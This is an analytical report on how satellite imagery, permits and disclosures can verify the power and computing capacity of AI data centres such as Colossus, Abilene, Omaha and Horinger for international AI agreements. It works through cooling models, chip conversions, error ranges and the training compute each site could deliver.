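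Work on a large substation next to the building is a good early clue that it will be a data centre, because an ordinary warehouse needs far less power. Another is long rows of small concrete bases beside the halls, which suggest generators or chillers. A wide paved apron with room for lorries to turn suggests loading bays instead. A factory is harder to rule out, since it may also need a substation and cooling.

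Companies also repeat their designs. Epoch AI had read that Amazon was building data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, but did not know exactly where. It found freshly cleared land and large buildings in pictures of the area, and confirmed what they were by comparing them with an Amazon data centre it had already identified in Indiana. This works only while the company keeps to its design. Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio combines the company's usual buildings with rented space and weatherproof tents, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, and an analyst looking only for the usual buildings would miss the tents.

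#### Mistakes to expect

Analysts can misread substations in several ways. The oldest of the three at Colossus supplies xAI with only 8 MW, so an analyst who assumed that all three were of similar size would badly misjudge the site's power supply. At Ajman, the local utility's power station, a white-roofed rectangular building, stood beside the site before construction began. Someone used to the open substations of the United States could easily mistake it for a small data hall. Epoch AI notes that in China, analysts can still identify covered substations by the cables coming out of them.

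Phased construction makes it hard to say when a site is finished. Epoch AI notes that very large data centres open in stages, which companies do not always explain in their announcements. If an owner declares 1,000 MW for a campus where two of ten buildings are standing, the declaration may honestly describe the plan but greatly overstate what exists. A useful declaration would therefore list each building's capacity and opening date. The verifier should also keep checking images of the site after it officially opens. In October 2025, when Colossus had been running for more than a year, an unpaved lot next to its car park held what were probably mobile containers, a sign that building work might still be going on.

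Work can also stop partway, as it did in January 2025 when Microsoft paused the second phase of its Fairwater data centre in Wisconsin. In a series of pictures, a pause looks like a lack of change, and so does a long spell of cloud if the analyst keeps reusing the last clear image. The record should therefore include failed attempts to photograph the site, because three clear pictures in a row without progress are evidence of a pause, while three cloudy ones leave the question open.

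## Estimating power capacity from cooling and electrical equipment

Once a data centre's outdoor equipment is installed, analysts can estimate how much power its computers can use. The best-documented public method is the cooling model that Epoch AI uses for its database. An Epoch AI researcher told 404 Media that cooling is "a very useful clue for figuring out the power consumption".

The model estimates the most heat the installed equipment could remove. It can't estimate how much the equipment is removing on a given day because, as the Federation of American Scientists points out, pictures don't show how fast the fans are turning.

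### How the cooling model works

The analyst first has to identify the type of cooling, because the model treats air-cooled chillers and cooling towers differently. The next step is to count the units and the fans on each one, and to measure the fans and the floor area of a unit. Epoch AI compared these features with the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and fitted a regression, which gives the typical capacity of a unit from what is visible. For an air-cooled chiller, the number of fans is enough to read off an estimate. Two formulas then turn cooling into power:

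$$\text{IT power} = \frac{\text{capacity per cooling unit} \times \text{number of units}}{\text{cooling overhead}}$$

$$\text{facility power} = \text{IT power} \times \text{peak PUE}$$

The cooling overhead allows for heat from sources other than the computers, such as power supplies and lighting. The cooling capacity should therefore lie between IT power and facility power, and the overhead between 1 and the peak PUE. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells its own data centre model, gives a rule of thumb that the cooling system itself uses 60 to 80% of the electricity that doesn't reach the computers. At a site with 100 MW of IT power and a peak PUE of 1.4, that leaves 8 to 16 of the other 40 MW for power conversion, lighting and offices. The cooling then has to remove 108 to 116 MW of heat, so the overhead is about 1.1 or 1.2.

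The choice of peak PUE matters more for the second formula. Epoch AI puts the 96 data centres in its database at 15.1 GW of IT power and 19.6 GW of facility power, an average ratio of 1.3. An analyst who used 1.2 for a site where the true value was 1.4 would underestimate facility power by 14%, even if they counted the fans correctly.

### Seven cooling towers in Omaha

A picture of one building at Google's data centre in Omaha shows seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model estimates their total capacity at 210.5 MW, or about 30 MW per tower and 15 MW per fan.

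Epoch AI could check this figure because a permit document states how much water the towers can handle, 144,480 gallons per minute. By the industry's standard conversion, three gallons per minute make one "cooling tower ton", which stands for 15,000 British thermal units of heat per hour, or 4,396 watts:

$$\frac{144{,}480}{3} \times 4{,}396\ \text{W} \approx 211.7\ \text{MW}$$

The two figures differ by less than 1%, which is impressive for a method that starts with circles on a roof. But the permit figure is also an estimate, because converting water flow to heat assumes that the water cools by 10 °F (about 5.6 °C) in the tower. If it cooled by 12 °F, the same flow would carry away 20% more heat. The model reproduced the towers' nominal rating, but nobody has published how much heat they remove on a hot afternoon.

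The next step, estimating IT power from cooling capacity, works much less well. With Epoch AI's usual peak PUE of 1.2 for Google, the overhead factor is between 1 and 1.2, so 210.5 MW of cooling should correspond to 175 to 210 MW of IT power. But Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026), its database entry for the site, gives each building only 79 MW. The towers beside this one building could apparently remove more than twice the heat its computers produce. Google may have wanted spare towers for maintenance or room for hotter racks later.

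Cooling capacity is safer to use as an upper limit on computing power than as an estimate of it. Computers will overheat if they draw much more power than the cooling can remove, but they can run on far less. An owner who declares 79 MW but has cooling equipment for 210 MW may have built spare capacity, and a picture of the cooling towers can't show whether that is so.

### How accurate the estimates are

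Epoch AI gives three figures for the model's accuracy. They measure different things, so quoting any one of them as "the" error would be a mistake. The table applies each figure to an estimate of 100 MW.

| Evidence | What it compares | Range around an estimate of 100 MW |
|---|---|---|
| Product specifications: up to a factor of 2 either way | Predicted cooling capacity with what a unit could deliver under different operating conditions | 50–200 MW |
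| Reference values: predictions were 77% to 118% of them | Predictions with another estimate for the same site, such as IT power worked out from the number of chips | 85–130 MW |
| Expected error: within a factor of 1.4 in 80% of cases | Estimated IT power with actual IT power | 71–140 MW |

The factor of 2 comes from the conditions under which the equipment runs. For example, a chiller can remove more heat when the outside air is cool, so the same chiller may have a higher capacity in Nebraska than in Ajman. Epoch AI has not seen errors this large in practice.

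The comparison with reference values probably overstates the model's accuracy. The largest error was higher before Epoch AI tuned the model, partly on the same reference data, so some of the agreement comes from that tuning. The reference values are also partly estimates, although Epoch AI trusts a figure based on a known number of chips more than one based on cooling.

The factor of 1.4 is the most useful for a verifier because it concerns IT power at any given site. One estimate in five still falls outside that range, possibly by a large margin.

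Epoch AI obtained the true cooling capacity in only two cases, and it calls its estimates for both "near-perfect". Two cases are weak evidence, because a model that missed by more than 10% half the time would still come within 10% at both sites one time in four. A near-perfect estimate of cooling capacity can also come with a poor estimate of IT power, as it did at Omaha.

Overlooking one cooling unit causes a smaller percentage error at a site with more units. Missing one of Omaha's seven towers lowers the estimate by 14%, while missing one chiller in a group of 120 lowers it by less than 1%. An error repeated on every unit, however, doesn't shrink as the number of units grows. If a blurred image leads an analyst to count 20 fans on every chiller at Abilene instead of 24, and capacity is roughly proportional to the number of fans, the estimate for the whole site will be a sixth too low.

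### Counting chillers before the company disclosed its power

SemiAnalysis counted 119 air-cooled chillers at Colossus 2 on 22 August 2025 and estimated their capacity at roughly 200 MW. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) counts 121 on 8 September and also estimates 200 MW, or about 1.65 MW per chiller. A site with 100 MW of IT power would need 60 to 70 chillers of this size.

SpaceX, the site's current owner, later said in a securities filing that the first cluster had about 110,000 of Nvidia's GB200 processors and about 210 MW of "compute power". Epoch AI takes this to mean the power of the servers alone and adds 14% for the other computing equipment, which gives 239 MW of IT power. The estimate from the chiller count was 5% below SpaceX's figure, or 16% below Epoch AI's reading of it. Either is a good result, and they differ only because the filing doesn't define "compute power".

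In January 2026 the same method contradicted a public claim. Tom's Hardware reported that Colossus 2 was nowhere near its claimed 1 GW, because satellite images showed only about 350 MW of cooling. The claim was almost three times that figure, a gap well beyond the model's usual error. However, xAI was adding cooling quickly, with one array of large fans nearly complete that month and two more under construction.

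According to Epoch AI, by mid-June the cooling could support about 850 MW of IT power and the power supply about 900 MW. The entry lists 946 MW, which is the roughly 830 MW of server power given in the filing plus the same 14%. The two equipment estimates are 10% and 5% lower. They support the claim that a very large expansion took place, but they don't independently confirm the 946 MW figure.

### Six sources at Abilene

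Several sources are better than one if they really are of different kinds. For Stargate Abilene, Epoch AI found six sources on power, including company reports and calculations from cooling equipment and chips. They gave estimates of 139 to 190 MW for the facility power of each building. The highest figure was 37% above the lowest, even though Abilene is one of the best-documented AI data centres in the world. Epoch AI settled on 147 MW as the most trustworthy and consistent value. The midpoint of the range would have been 12% higher, so the group's judgement of its sources noticeably affected the estimate.

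The substations' capacity supports the lower figure. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026) mentions one substation of 200 MW and one of 1 GW, for a total of 1.2 GW, or 150 MW for each of the eight buildings. The same entry gives 103 MW of IT power per building, which implies a peak PUE of about 1.43.

On 10 September 2026 an executive at Oracle, which owns the chips, said that the six buildings delivered so far represented 618 MW, an average of 103 MW each. Crusoe, the site's developer, had already reported 103 MW per building, and Oracle may have been repeating the same design figure. If so, the two companies count as one source. A verifier should find out where each number came from before treating agreement between them as evidence.

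Epoch AI's largest known mistake at Abilene was about timing. The third and fourth buildings looked complete in an image from 24 March 2026, and Epoch AI had dated their opening to 1 April. On 22 April Oracle posted that 200 MW was operational, which matched the capacity of only two buildings. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records that the group then moved the opening of the other two to late May. For three weeks it had overstated the operating capacity by a factor of two, although its figure for each building was fine. Oracle's statement in September changed the total only slightly. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026) shows that the group revised the planned IT power from 843 to 824 MW the following month.

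### Substations, turbines and cooling at Colossus

In July 2024 the Memphis utility published a satellite picture of the first Colossus site that labeled the oldest of the three substations as 8 MW and a planned one as 150 MW. The third covers about as much ground as the 150 MW one, so the Federation of American Scientists inferred that it could supply about the same. This agrees with what the utility reported in May 2025. It said that xAI was receiving 8 MW from the old substation and 142 MW from the new one, and had requested another 150 MW, for which a further substation was under construction.

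The Federation's study came out after that statement, so this was not a blind test. The inference also depended on comparison with a neighboring substation of known capacity. Without one, an analyst can see the transformers but has little idea how much power they can carry.

Estimates from the cooling equipment ranged from about 200 to 500 MW, which the Federation considers consistent with the published 300 MW. A range that wide is also consistent with 200 or 500 MW, so it could rule out a declaration of 100 MW but little else.

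A more careful comparison has to include the gas turbines. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) puts the site's IT power at 340 MW. In May 2026 Anthropic, which now uses the whole site, gave a figure of more than 300 MW, presumably also IT power. The grid supplies only 300 MW, which at a peak PUE of 1.4 would leave 214 MW for the computers. Cleanview counts 12 turbines of about 16.5 MW each, adding 198 MW. The total of 498 MW supports

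$$\frac{498\ \text{MW}}{1.4} \approx 356\ \text{MW}$$

of IT power, within 5% of the estimate in the database. An analyst who looked only at the substations would have been more than a third too low. Cleanview also counts 119 large batteries with about 120 MW of capacity, but these should stay out of the sum because batteries only store electricity that comes from somewhere else.

The estimate also depends on the date of the picture. By September 2025 workers had removed some of the air-cooled chillers and were adding large cooling towers, while the third substation looked finished but had no visible connection to the building. Epoch AI lowered its estimate from 340 to 268 MW for several weeks and then raised it again. By February 2026 only the towers remained in use, and red cables linked the substation to the building. Counting all the equipment there in September would have included a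 power supply that the computers could not yet use.

### Fairwater: dry coolers taken for cooling towers

Misidentifying the cooling equipment can cause a much larger error than miscounting it. Epoch AI applied its cooling tower model to Microsoft's Fairwater data centre in Wisconsin and got 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The group later learned that the fans belonged to air-cooled condensers. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* (2026) now gives the first building 369 MW of IT power, about a quarter of the original estimate.

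Dry coolers are easy to mistake for cooling towers from above. Data Center Frontier's *Inside Microsoft's Global AI Infrastructure* describes 172 fans at Fairwater, each 20 feet (6.1 metres) across, slightly wider than the fans in Omaha. They blow air over the fins of heat exchangers, and the water inside stays in a closed loop that Microsoft fills once. Because no water evaporates, a dry cooler can only warm the air passing through it, so each fan removes much less heat than a fan of the same size on a cooling tower. At Omaha's 15 MW per fan, Fairwater's 172 fans would add up to about 2.6 GW, more than Epoch AI expects the computers in all eleven planned buildings to use.

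Comparing the result with the size of the building exposed the error in this case, but a smaller error of the same kind might have passed unnoticed. Water vapour is another clue, because it can form visible clouds above a cooling tower in cold weather. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) reports some above towers in Inner Mongolia in March. Dry coolers produce no vapour, so one good winter picture showing it over the fans would rule them out. A picture without vapour proves little, since the tower may be off. Drone pictures can also help, and Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* (2026) used them for Microsoft's other Fairwater site.

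Epoch AI's *Microsoft’s Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* (2025) projected that the Wisconsin site's four buildings would use 3.3 GW of facility power, or about 0.8 GW each, but described these figures as more speculative than usual. Eight months later, the estimate for the first building was 369 MW of IT power, or about 440 MW of facility power at a peak PUE of 1.2. The estimate for a single building had fallen by about half, although the site totals are hard to compare because Microsoft had redesigned later parts of the campus. If Microsoft had declared 440 MW for the building under an agreement in November 2025, a verifier relying on the published estimate could have accused it of hiding half its capacity.

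### Buildings with no cooling equipment to count

Epoch AI excludes Amazon's standard data centre design, which has no obvious fans outside, from its cooling model. This is a serious gap because Amazon is one of the largest owners of AI chips. In Epoch AI's database, the site with the most IT power, at 1,037 MW, is the one Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. For buildings of the standard design, analysts have to estimate power from generators, permits, company statements or the number of chips. Part of the difficulty is that the cooling is hard to make out from directly overhead, and a slanted picture of the walls might reveal more.

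Water-cooled chillers housed indoors normally send their heat to outdoor cooling towers, which the analyst can count instead. Where both the chillers and the towers are visible, adding their capacities would count the same heat twice.

### Why generators and substations can mislead

Generators can be used instead of cooling equipment to estimate a facility's power, but the estimate may be too low. Many data centres have enough generators to carry the full peak load if the grid fails. However, Epoch AI warns that backup capacity is sometimes much lower than peak power, and increasingly so at the largest AI data centres. An owner can let some of the computers stop during a power cut, so having few generators does not prove that a site is small.

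Overhead images also don't show a generator's rating. The 238 units planned for one of Amazon's sites would supply 476 MW at 2 MW each, or 714 MW at 3 MW each. In the United States, the rating is usually listed in the air quality permit.

Power estimates based on substations alone can be too low or too high. At Colossus they would have been too low, because turbines supplied the rest of the power. At Abilene they would temporarily have been too high. By January 2026 the 1 GW substation there was close to completion, which would bring the total to 1.2 GW, but only two buildings were running, and they needed about 294 MW. An analyst using substation capacity would have estimated four times that amount. The 1.2 GW figure was, however, a good guide to what the site would need once all eight buildings were open. Substations are probably more useful for judging an owner's plans than for checking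 a declaration of present capacity.

### Sites without permits

The successful cases often used permits. A permit confirmed the cooling capacity at Omaha, and a permit application for the first two buildings at Abilene included blueprints. Local governments in the United States differ in what they publish. The variation is even greater across the world, and many countries publish nothing comparable.

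Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) estimates the IT power of a data centre in Inner Mongolia at 221 MW from satellite images, the cooling model and assumptions about chips, with no permit or company disclosure to check the result. With the factor of 1.4, the true value would lie between 158 and 309 MW in four cases out of five. That range may be too narrow, because most sites in the database are American. If Chinese manufacturers build chillers or cooling towers that perform differently from those in the regression, the estimates for Chinese sites will all be wrong in the same direction, and averaging over many sites would not remove the error.

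This problem matters less for comparisons within a single campus. Epoch AI concluded that two of the three zones at Huawei's Horinger campus had enough cooling for AI work and the third did not. If all three use similar equipment, that conclusion holds even when the capacity of each tower is uncertain.

The totals for Horinger are less firm. On 6 November 2026 Epoch AI lowered its estimate for the buildings in operation from 184 to 170 MW. Six days later Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, gave the campus "up to 286 megawatts" of IT power for AI. The figures don't necessarily conflict, since 286 MW is an upper limit and 170 MW covers only buildings that appeared to be running. But a declaration of 250 MW would be within the first figure and well above the second.

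An agreement could make up for the missing permits by requiring owners to declare the manufacturer, model, number and rated capacity of their cooling units, along with the ratings of their generators and any equipment they hold in reserve. The verifier could look up the declared model's dimensions, check them against the picture and count the units. It would need the regression only for equipment that did not match the declaration. None of this information would reveal anything about the chips. A permit supplied some of this information for Omaha's towers, and without it nobody outside Google would know how accurate the estimate was.

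## From power capacity to computing capacity and use

Even with an exact power figure, the verifier could not work out how much computing a site can do. With 100 MW of IT power, an owner can run about 69,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips or 48,000 of a newer type, and the newer chips would do far more arithmetic in total. The verifier therefore has to know or guess which chips are inside.

### From megawatts to chips

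Epoch AI starts by dividing a site's IT power by the power that each chip needs, including its share of the equipment around it:

$$\text{number of chips} = \frac{\text{IT power}}{\text{chip power} \times \text{server overhead} \times \text{IT overhead}}$$

Server overhead is the power of a whole AI server, including its ordinary processors, memory and networking, divided by the power of its AI chips alone. IT overhead, which Epoch AI sets at 1.14, allows for computing equipment outside the AI servers. The site's total computing capacity is the number of chips multiplied by the H100-equivalents (H100e) of one chip. One H100e is 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations per second.

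An H100 draws 700 watts. Nvidia's data sheet for the DGX H100, a server with eight of these chips, gives a maximum of 10.2 kilowatts, or 1,275 watts per chip, so the server overhead is a factor of about 1.8. Multiplying 1,275 watts by 1.14 gives 1,454 watts per chip, so 100 MW can power about 69,000 H100s.

The table repeats the calculation for Nvidia's B200, a newer chip that the company sells in eight-chip servers and in the 72-chip GB200 NVL72 rack. For the rack, Epoch AI combines the two overheads into a factor of 1.74, which raises the power per chip from 1,200 watts to 2,088.

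| Equipment | Power per chip, with overheads | Chips in 100 MW | H100e per chip | H100e in 100 MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 in DGX H100 servers | 1,454 W | 69,000 | 1 | 69,000 |
| B200 in DGX B200 servers | 2,038 W | 49,000 | 2.27 | 112,000 |
| B200 in GB200 NVL72 racks | 2,088 W | 48,000 | 2.53 | 121,000 |

The last row has a third fewer chips than the ceiling of 72,000 because that ceiling is based on 100 kilowatts per rack. At these data-sheet values, a rack draws about 132 kilowatts, or 150 including its share of the other computing equipment.

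SpaceX's securities filing on Colossus 2 allows a rough check of the formula. For servers holding 110,000 GB200 chips, the formula gives 201 MW, 4% less than the 210 MW of "compute power" in the filing.

Other researchers use rougher conversions. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, put 10,000 H100e at about 10 MW, which would mean 100,000 in 100 MW. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, put 5,000 H100s at about 6 MW, which would mean 83,000. The highest of the three estimates is 45% above the lowest, although all three are for the same chip. An agreement that sets limits in chips and checks them in megawatts, or the reverse, would have to specify the conversion in its text.

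Chip names can also cause errors. Strictly speaking, a "GB200" is a module with two B200 chips, but Epoch AI finds that people in the industry who mention 50,000 GB200s usually mean 50,000 single chips. An analyst who misreads the term is off by a factor of two. Knowing the power capacity can help determine which meaning was intended. If SpaceX had meant 110,000 modules, its 210 MW would provide only 955 watts for each of the 220,000 chips, less than the chip alone can draw.

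### Equal power, unequal computing

The next table gives the same measure for four sites in Epoch AI's database as of late 2026. TPUs are Google's own AI chips.

| Site | Chips | IT power | H100e | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Horinger, Inner Mongolia | Huawei Ascend 910B and 910C | 170 MW | 81,000 | 476 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon Trainium | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | 789 |
| Google Omaha, Nebraska | Several generations of TPU | 237 MW | 199,000 | 840 |
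| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Nvidia GPUs | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | 1,237 |

Abilene gets 2.6 times as much computing capacity from each megawatt as Horinger does. It has 25% more computing capacity than New Carlisle and uses a fifth less power. If an owner declared 100 MW and nothing else, the site could have between 48,000 H100e, at Horinger's ratio, and 124,000, at Abilene's.

These ratios are estimates, because Epoch AI usually doesn't know which chips a site has. It infers them from who owns the site and when it opened, using its estimates of which chips each company was buying at the time and assuming that chips go into use three months after they are sold. For a Microsoft data centre that was running by the second quarter of 2025, for example, it assumes B200s. The ratio for Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta is 1,209 H100e per MW, almost exactly the 1,210 in the last row of the first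 table. The figures probably match only because Epoch AI used the same formula, not because anyone has checked the building.

Circular reasoning is also a risk. Epoch AI's estimates of which chips xAI owns come from its analysis of xAI's data centres, and its estimates for Amazon come partly from its analysis of Amazon's data centres. Using those estimates to work out which chips are in the same data centres would add no new information. Epoch AI says it avoids this by relying only on the independent parts of its ownership data.

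The figures for chips from other makers rest on weaker assumptions than those for Nvidia's. Epoch AI applies the same factor of 1.74 to them, although it comes from an Nvidia rack. If Huawei's servers needed a factor of 2, the formula would overstate the number of chips in a given amount of power by 15%. H100e also counts 8-bit arithmetic on either whole numbers or floating-point numbers, which can represent fractions and a much wider range of sizes. Most large training runs use floating-point numbers, so H100e would overstate the training performance of a chip that is fast only with whole numbers.

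The ratios also go out of date quickly. Epoch AI projects that Omaha will have 904,000 H100e on 395 MW by the third quarter of 2028, or 2,289 H100e per MW. That is 2.7 times the site's current ratio. A verifier who kept using the current ratio would estimate 332,000 H100e, little more than a third of the projected total.

### What the roof hides

A building with enough power and cooling for 100,000 chips may contain far fewer. For Huawei's Horinger campus, Epoch AI multiplies the number of chips each building can hold by 76%, the reported share of racks in use across the surrounding Horinger New Area. If all of the campus's racks were in use, it would have about 107,000 H100e instead of 81,000. If only half were, it would have about 53,000. The cooling towers would look the same from above in each case, though an analyst might see fewer fans turning.

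Installing all the servers in a new building takes time. Epoch AI allows three months for this after the completion of Horinger's second building. For part of that time, the building looks finished but does no computing. An owner who declared its full capacity at completion would be overstating it, but overhead images would not show by how much.

Owners can also replace chips without changing anything outside. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the computing performance of AI chips per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 a year. Replacing three-year-old chips with current ones at that rate multiplies a site's capacity by

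$$1.6^3 \approx 4.1$$

without a single new cooling tower. Epoch AI's projection for Omaha may include something of the kind. The site gains 158 MW and 705,000 H100e, or almost 4,500 H100e for every added megawatt. That is 3.6 times Abilene's ratio, so either the new halls will get far more efficient chips than any in the table, or Google will also replace chips in the old ones. Lorries would have to deliver the new chips, but lorries come to data centres for many reasons.

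Records can supply some of the information that images lack. 404 Media quotes a note in which Epoch AI concluded that 110,000 GB200 chips were running at a site, because the turbines looked connected, there was little construction around them, and Elon Musk had tweeted about the chips earlier. The image helped to date when the chips started running, but their type and number came from Musk. SpaceX's filing later gave the same number for the first cluster at Colossus 2, so the tweets seem to have been accurate. Inspectors could not expect similar public statements from a government that wanted to hide its chips.

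Pictures do not show who uses the computers either. Images of the outside of Colossus 1 would not have shown that Anthropic had replaced xAI as the user. Even at Omaha, where Google owns the chips, Epoch AI labels its listing of Google DeepMind as the user "speculative".

### Heim and Pilz's objection

Such gaps are why Heim and Pilz said in late 2024 that satellite images reveal little about chips or power use. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), including Pilz, had earlier pointed out that knowing where computing hardware is and who owns it reveals little about how it is used.

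Epoch AI's cooling model partly addresses Heim and Pilz's point about power. It estimates how much power a site could use, but they were also discussing how much it actually uses.

Overhead imaging still cannot show which type of chip a site contains. Suppose an owner declares 69,000 H100s at a 100 MW site but has installed 48,000 B200s in GB200 racks. The site would have 76% more computing capacity than declared, with the same cooling equipment and substation. The GB200 racks are denser, so the halls could be smaller, but the owner can leave space between the racks. To detect the false declaration, somebody would have to go inside or get information from the chips.

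The uncertainty in a site's computing capacity depends on what else the verifier knows. Suppose an analyst estimates a site's power capacity at 100 MW, and the true value is between 71 and 140 MW. If the chips could be anything from Horinger's to Abilene's, the computing capacity is between about 34,000 and 173,000 H100e, a fivefold range. If reliable records show that the chips are the same as Abilene's, the range narrows to between 88,000 and 173,000 H100e, or about twofold, without more careful measurement of the fans.

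*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, predicts that overhead surveillance would reveal "major discrepancies between declared and actual infrastructure". Neither this prediction nor the Federation of American Scientists' defence of broad estimates contradicts Heim and Pilz's point about chips.

Scher and Thiergart conclude, more radically, that verifiers should mainly track chips from the factory onwards instead of watching data centres. They argue that an agreement on AI is concerned with chips, and that most data centres have none of the relevant ones. They cite a 2024 estimate that AI used less than a fifth of data centres' electricity. That share has probably risen since, and the largest new sites are built for AI, but the argument still holds for the many ordinary data centres that a verifier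 might otherwise have to examine. Scher and Thiergart also think that an agreement would benefit from monitoring both chips and data centres. Delivery records could identify the type of chip, and images could show whether the declared site has enough power to run all the chips delivered.

### Signs that a site is running

A verifier may also want to know whether the chips are in use. At Horinger, Epoch AI's best evidence of this came from the colours of the cooling fans in satellite images. Many imaging satellites record red, green and blue light a fraction of a second apart. Stationary objects line up in the finished image, but a spinning fan blade moves between recordings and leaves coloured smears.

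The table shows how Epoch AI used this and other signs for three of Horinger's buildings.

| Date | Building | Evidence | Epoch AI's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 June 2025 | 1 | Structure complete, coloured smears on some tower fans | Running |
| 5 March 2026 | 1 | Water vapour above some towers | Still running |
| 5 March 2026 | 4 | Towers installed, but no vapour and a crane over the building | Not yet at full capacity |
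| 12 May 2026 | 4 | Structure complete, smears on some fans, cars parked in front | Running |
| 18 August 2026 | 5 | Structure complete, smears on some fans | Running |

Building 4 shows why such signs are worth looking for. In February 2025 it was structurally complete except for several cooling towers, but Epoch AI did not count it as running until almost 15 months later. An analyst who assumed that a nearly finished building would open within a few months, as Building 1 did, would have overstated the campus's capacity for about a year.

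Epoch AI's *Meta Eagle Mountain* describes similar evidence at a Meta site, where many fans had coloured smears and cars stood at the entrances of two buildings. Epoch AI calls this strong evidence that both buildings were operating. The smears are better evidence than the cars because they indicate that the fans were turning.

Turning fans show only that the cooling system is on. Engineers often test a new data centre with electric heaters before the servers arrive, and the fans have to turn during these tests too. At Horinger, only some of the fans had the smears that indicate turning, yet Epoch AI's estimates for the campus rose from 42 to 87 MW in May and from 87 to 170 MW in August. The images support the dates of these increases better than their size.

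A lack of smears is even weaker evidence, because some fans may be off on a cool day or because the site has more towers than it needs. A lack of water vapour is equally weak evidence. Several pictures taken in different weather would be much stronger evidence that a building is idle than any single picture.

#### Heat from orbit

A thermal camera could in principle show activity more directly. The Federation of American Scientists suggests looking for heat from the walls and roofs of data halls, from chillers and from substations, but leaves this to future research. SatVu, which sells thermal images, makes the boldest claims. Its *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) promises investors that 3.5-metre-resolution images can show when a site starts up, often days or weeks before the owner announces it, and which parts of its electrical and cooling equipment are under load.

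SatVu had no working satellite when it published this in January 2026. Its example was a picture of a large Bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, which SatVu (2025) had released the month before as a view of "near-real-time activity". According to Space.com's *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center*, the picture was most likely taken in 2023, before the company's first satellite, HotSat-1, failed that December. Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2* also traces the picture to HotSat-1, so it was probably at least two years old when SatVu used it.

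The picture suggests that a satellite can distinguish warm equipment from cold on a large site, but it cannot support the claim about start-up dates, which would take a series of pictures from before and after a site opened. SatVu also promises monitoring "regardless of weather", but thick cloud blocks the heat signal that thermal cameras record. HotSat-2 is now in orbit, so an independent group could test the claims by photographing a site whose owner publishes its hourly power use.

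Such a test should also check whether anyone can turn temperature into megawatts. For equipment that blows air over warm coils, the heat it removes is

$$\text{heat per second} = \text{mass of air per second} \times \text{specific heat of air} \times \text{temperature rise}$$

Warming a kilogram of air by 1 °C takes about one kilojoule. A site can therefore remove 100 MW of heat by blowing out 10,000 kilograms of air a second warmed by 10 °C, or 5,000 kilograms a second warmed by 20 °C. The site with the warmer air would look hotter, so an analyst cannot work out the heat removed from surface temperatures without also knowing the air flow. The heat from cooling towers is even harder to estimate, because much of it leaves in water vapour.

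Comparing equipment within one site is more promising. If half the chillers are warm and the other half are no warmer than the car park, some of the equipment is probably idle. But some unused capacity is normal. Epoch AI estimates that sites use, on average, 60 to 80% of their power capacity, because of idle time and maintenance. An apparent draw of 70 MW would therefore be no reason to doubt a declared capacity of 100 MW.

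### Why heat does not separate training from serving users

An agreement might restrict the training of new models but allow companies to keep serving users with existing ones. A thermal picture would not help to enforce that rule, because each megawatt produces the same heat whether the chips are training a model, answering a user's question or doing something unrelated to AI. For example, nobody could tell from the heat alone in SatVu's showpiece image that the machines at Rockdale are Bitcoin miners.

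Training AI and serving users draw power differently over time. In a large training run, thousands of chips work in step and pause together to exchange results, so their power use can jump up and down within seconds. When chips serve users, their power use changes more slowly, following the users' day. Baker and colleagues think that measurements such as power draw, taken by instruments at the data centre, may allow a verifier to distinguish developing AI from deploying it. A satellite, however, takes only one picture as it passes, and the cooling water smooths out any change in heat output that lasts only seconds.

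Comparing thermal images from the early evening and the middle of the night may not show whether a site is training models or serving users. A site that serves one region would probably be less active at night, but the outside air also cools then, which changes how hard the fans have to work. Other sites may have users in several time zones, or their operators may run research in the quiet hours. A steady temperature could therefore mean either a training run or a service that stays busy overnight.

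Sites that mix different kinds of work are hard to measure even with instruments on the ground. Scher and Thiergart warn that measuring a whole data centre's power would not work if the site also had power-hungry computers doing non-AI work, and suggest housing AI chips separately. The same problem arises if half of a campus trains models and the other half serves users.

Training a model also increasingly resembles serving it to users. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, a grader scores them, and the developer adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Much of the computing goes into producing the answers, which is the same work the chips do for a paying user. Even a detailed record of power use might not be enough to distinguish training from serving cleanly.

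### The largest training run in 90 days

What the verifier can calculate is the most training compute that a site could deliver in a given time:

$$\text{training compute} = \text{H100e} \times 1.979 \times 10^{15} \times \text{utilisation} \times \text{seconds}$$

Utilisation is the share of the chips' theoretical speed that a real run achieves. Assume that it is 40% and that Abilene's 1,019,000 H100e all work on one model for 90 days, or 7.776 million seconds:

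$$1{,}019{,}000 \times 1.979 \times 10^{15} \times 0.4 \times 7.776 \times 10^{6} \approx 6.3 \times 10^{27}$$

This is more than twelve times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. Horinger's 81,000 H100e could deliver 5 × 10²⁶ operations in the same time, about as many as Grok 4 took.

Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for international agreements, four of which would ban training runs above a fixed size. One sets the limit at 10²⁴ operations, another at 10²⁵ and the other two at 10²⁷. The table shows how quickly different sites would reach the two higher limits at 40% utilisation.

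| Site | Largest run in 90 days | Time to reach 10²⁵ | Time to reach 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 MW of H100s | 4.2 × 10²⁶ | 2.1 days | 213 days |
| Huawei Horinger | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 1.8 days | 181 days |
| 100 MW of GB200 racks | 7.4 × 10²⁶ | 1.2 days | 121 days |
| Stargate Abilene | 6.3 × 10²⁷ | 3.4 hours | 14 days |

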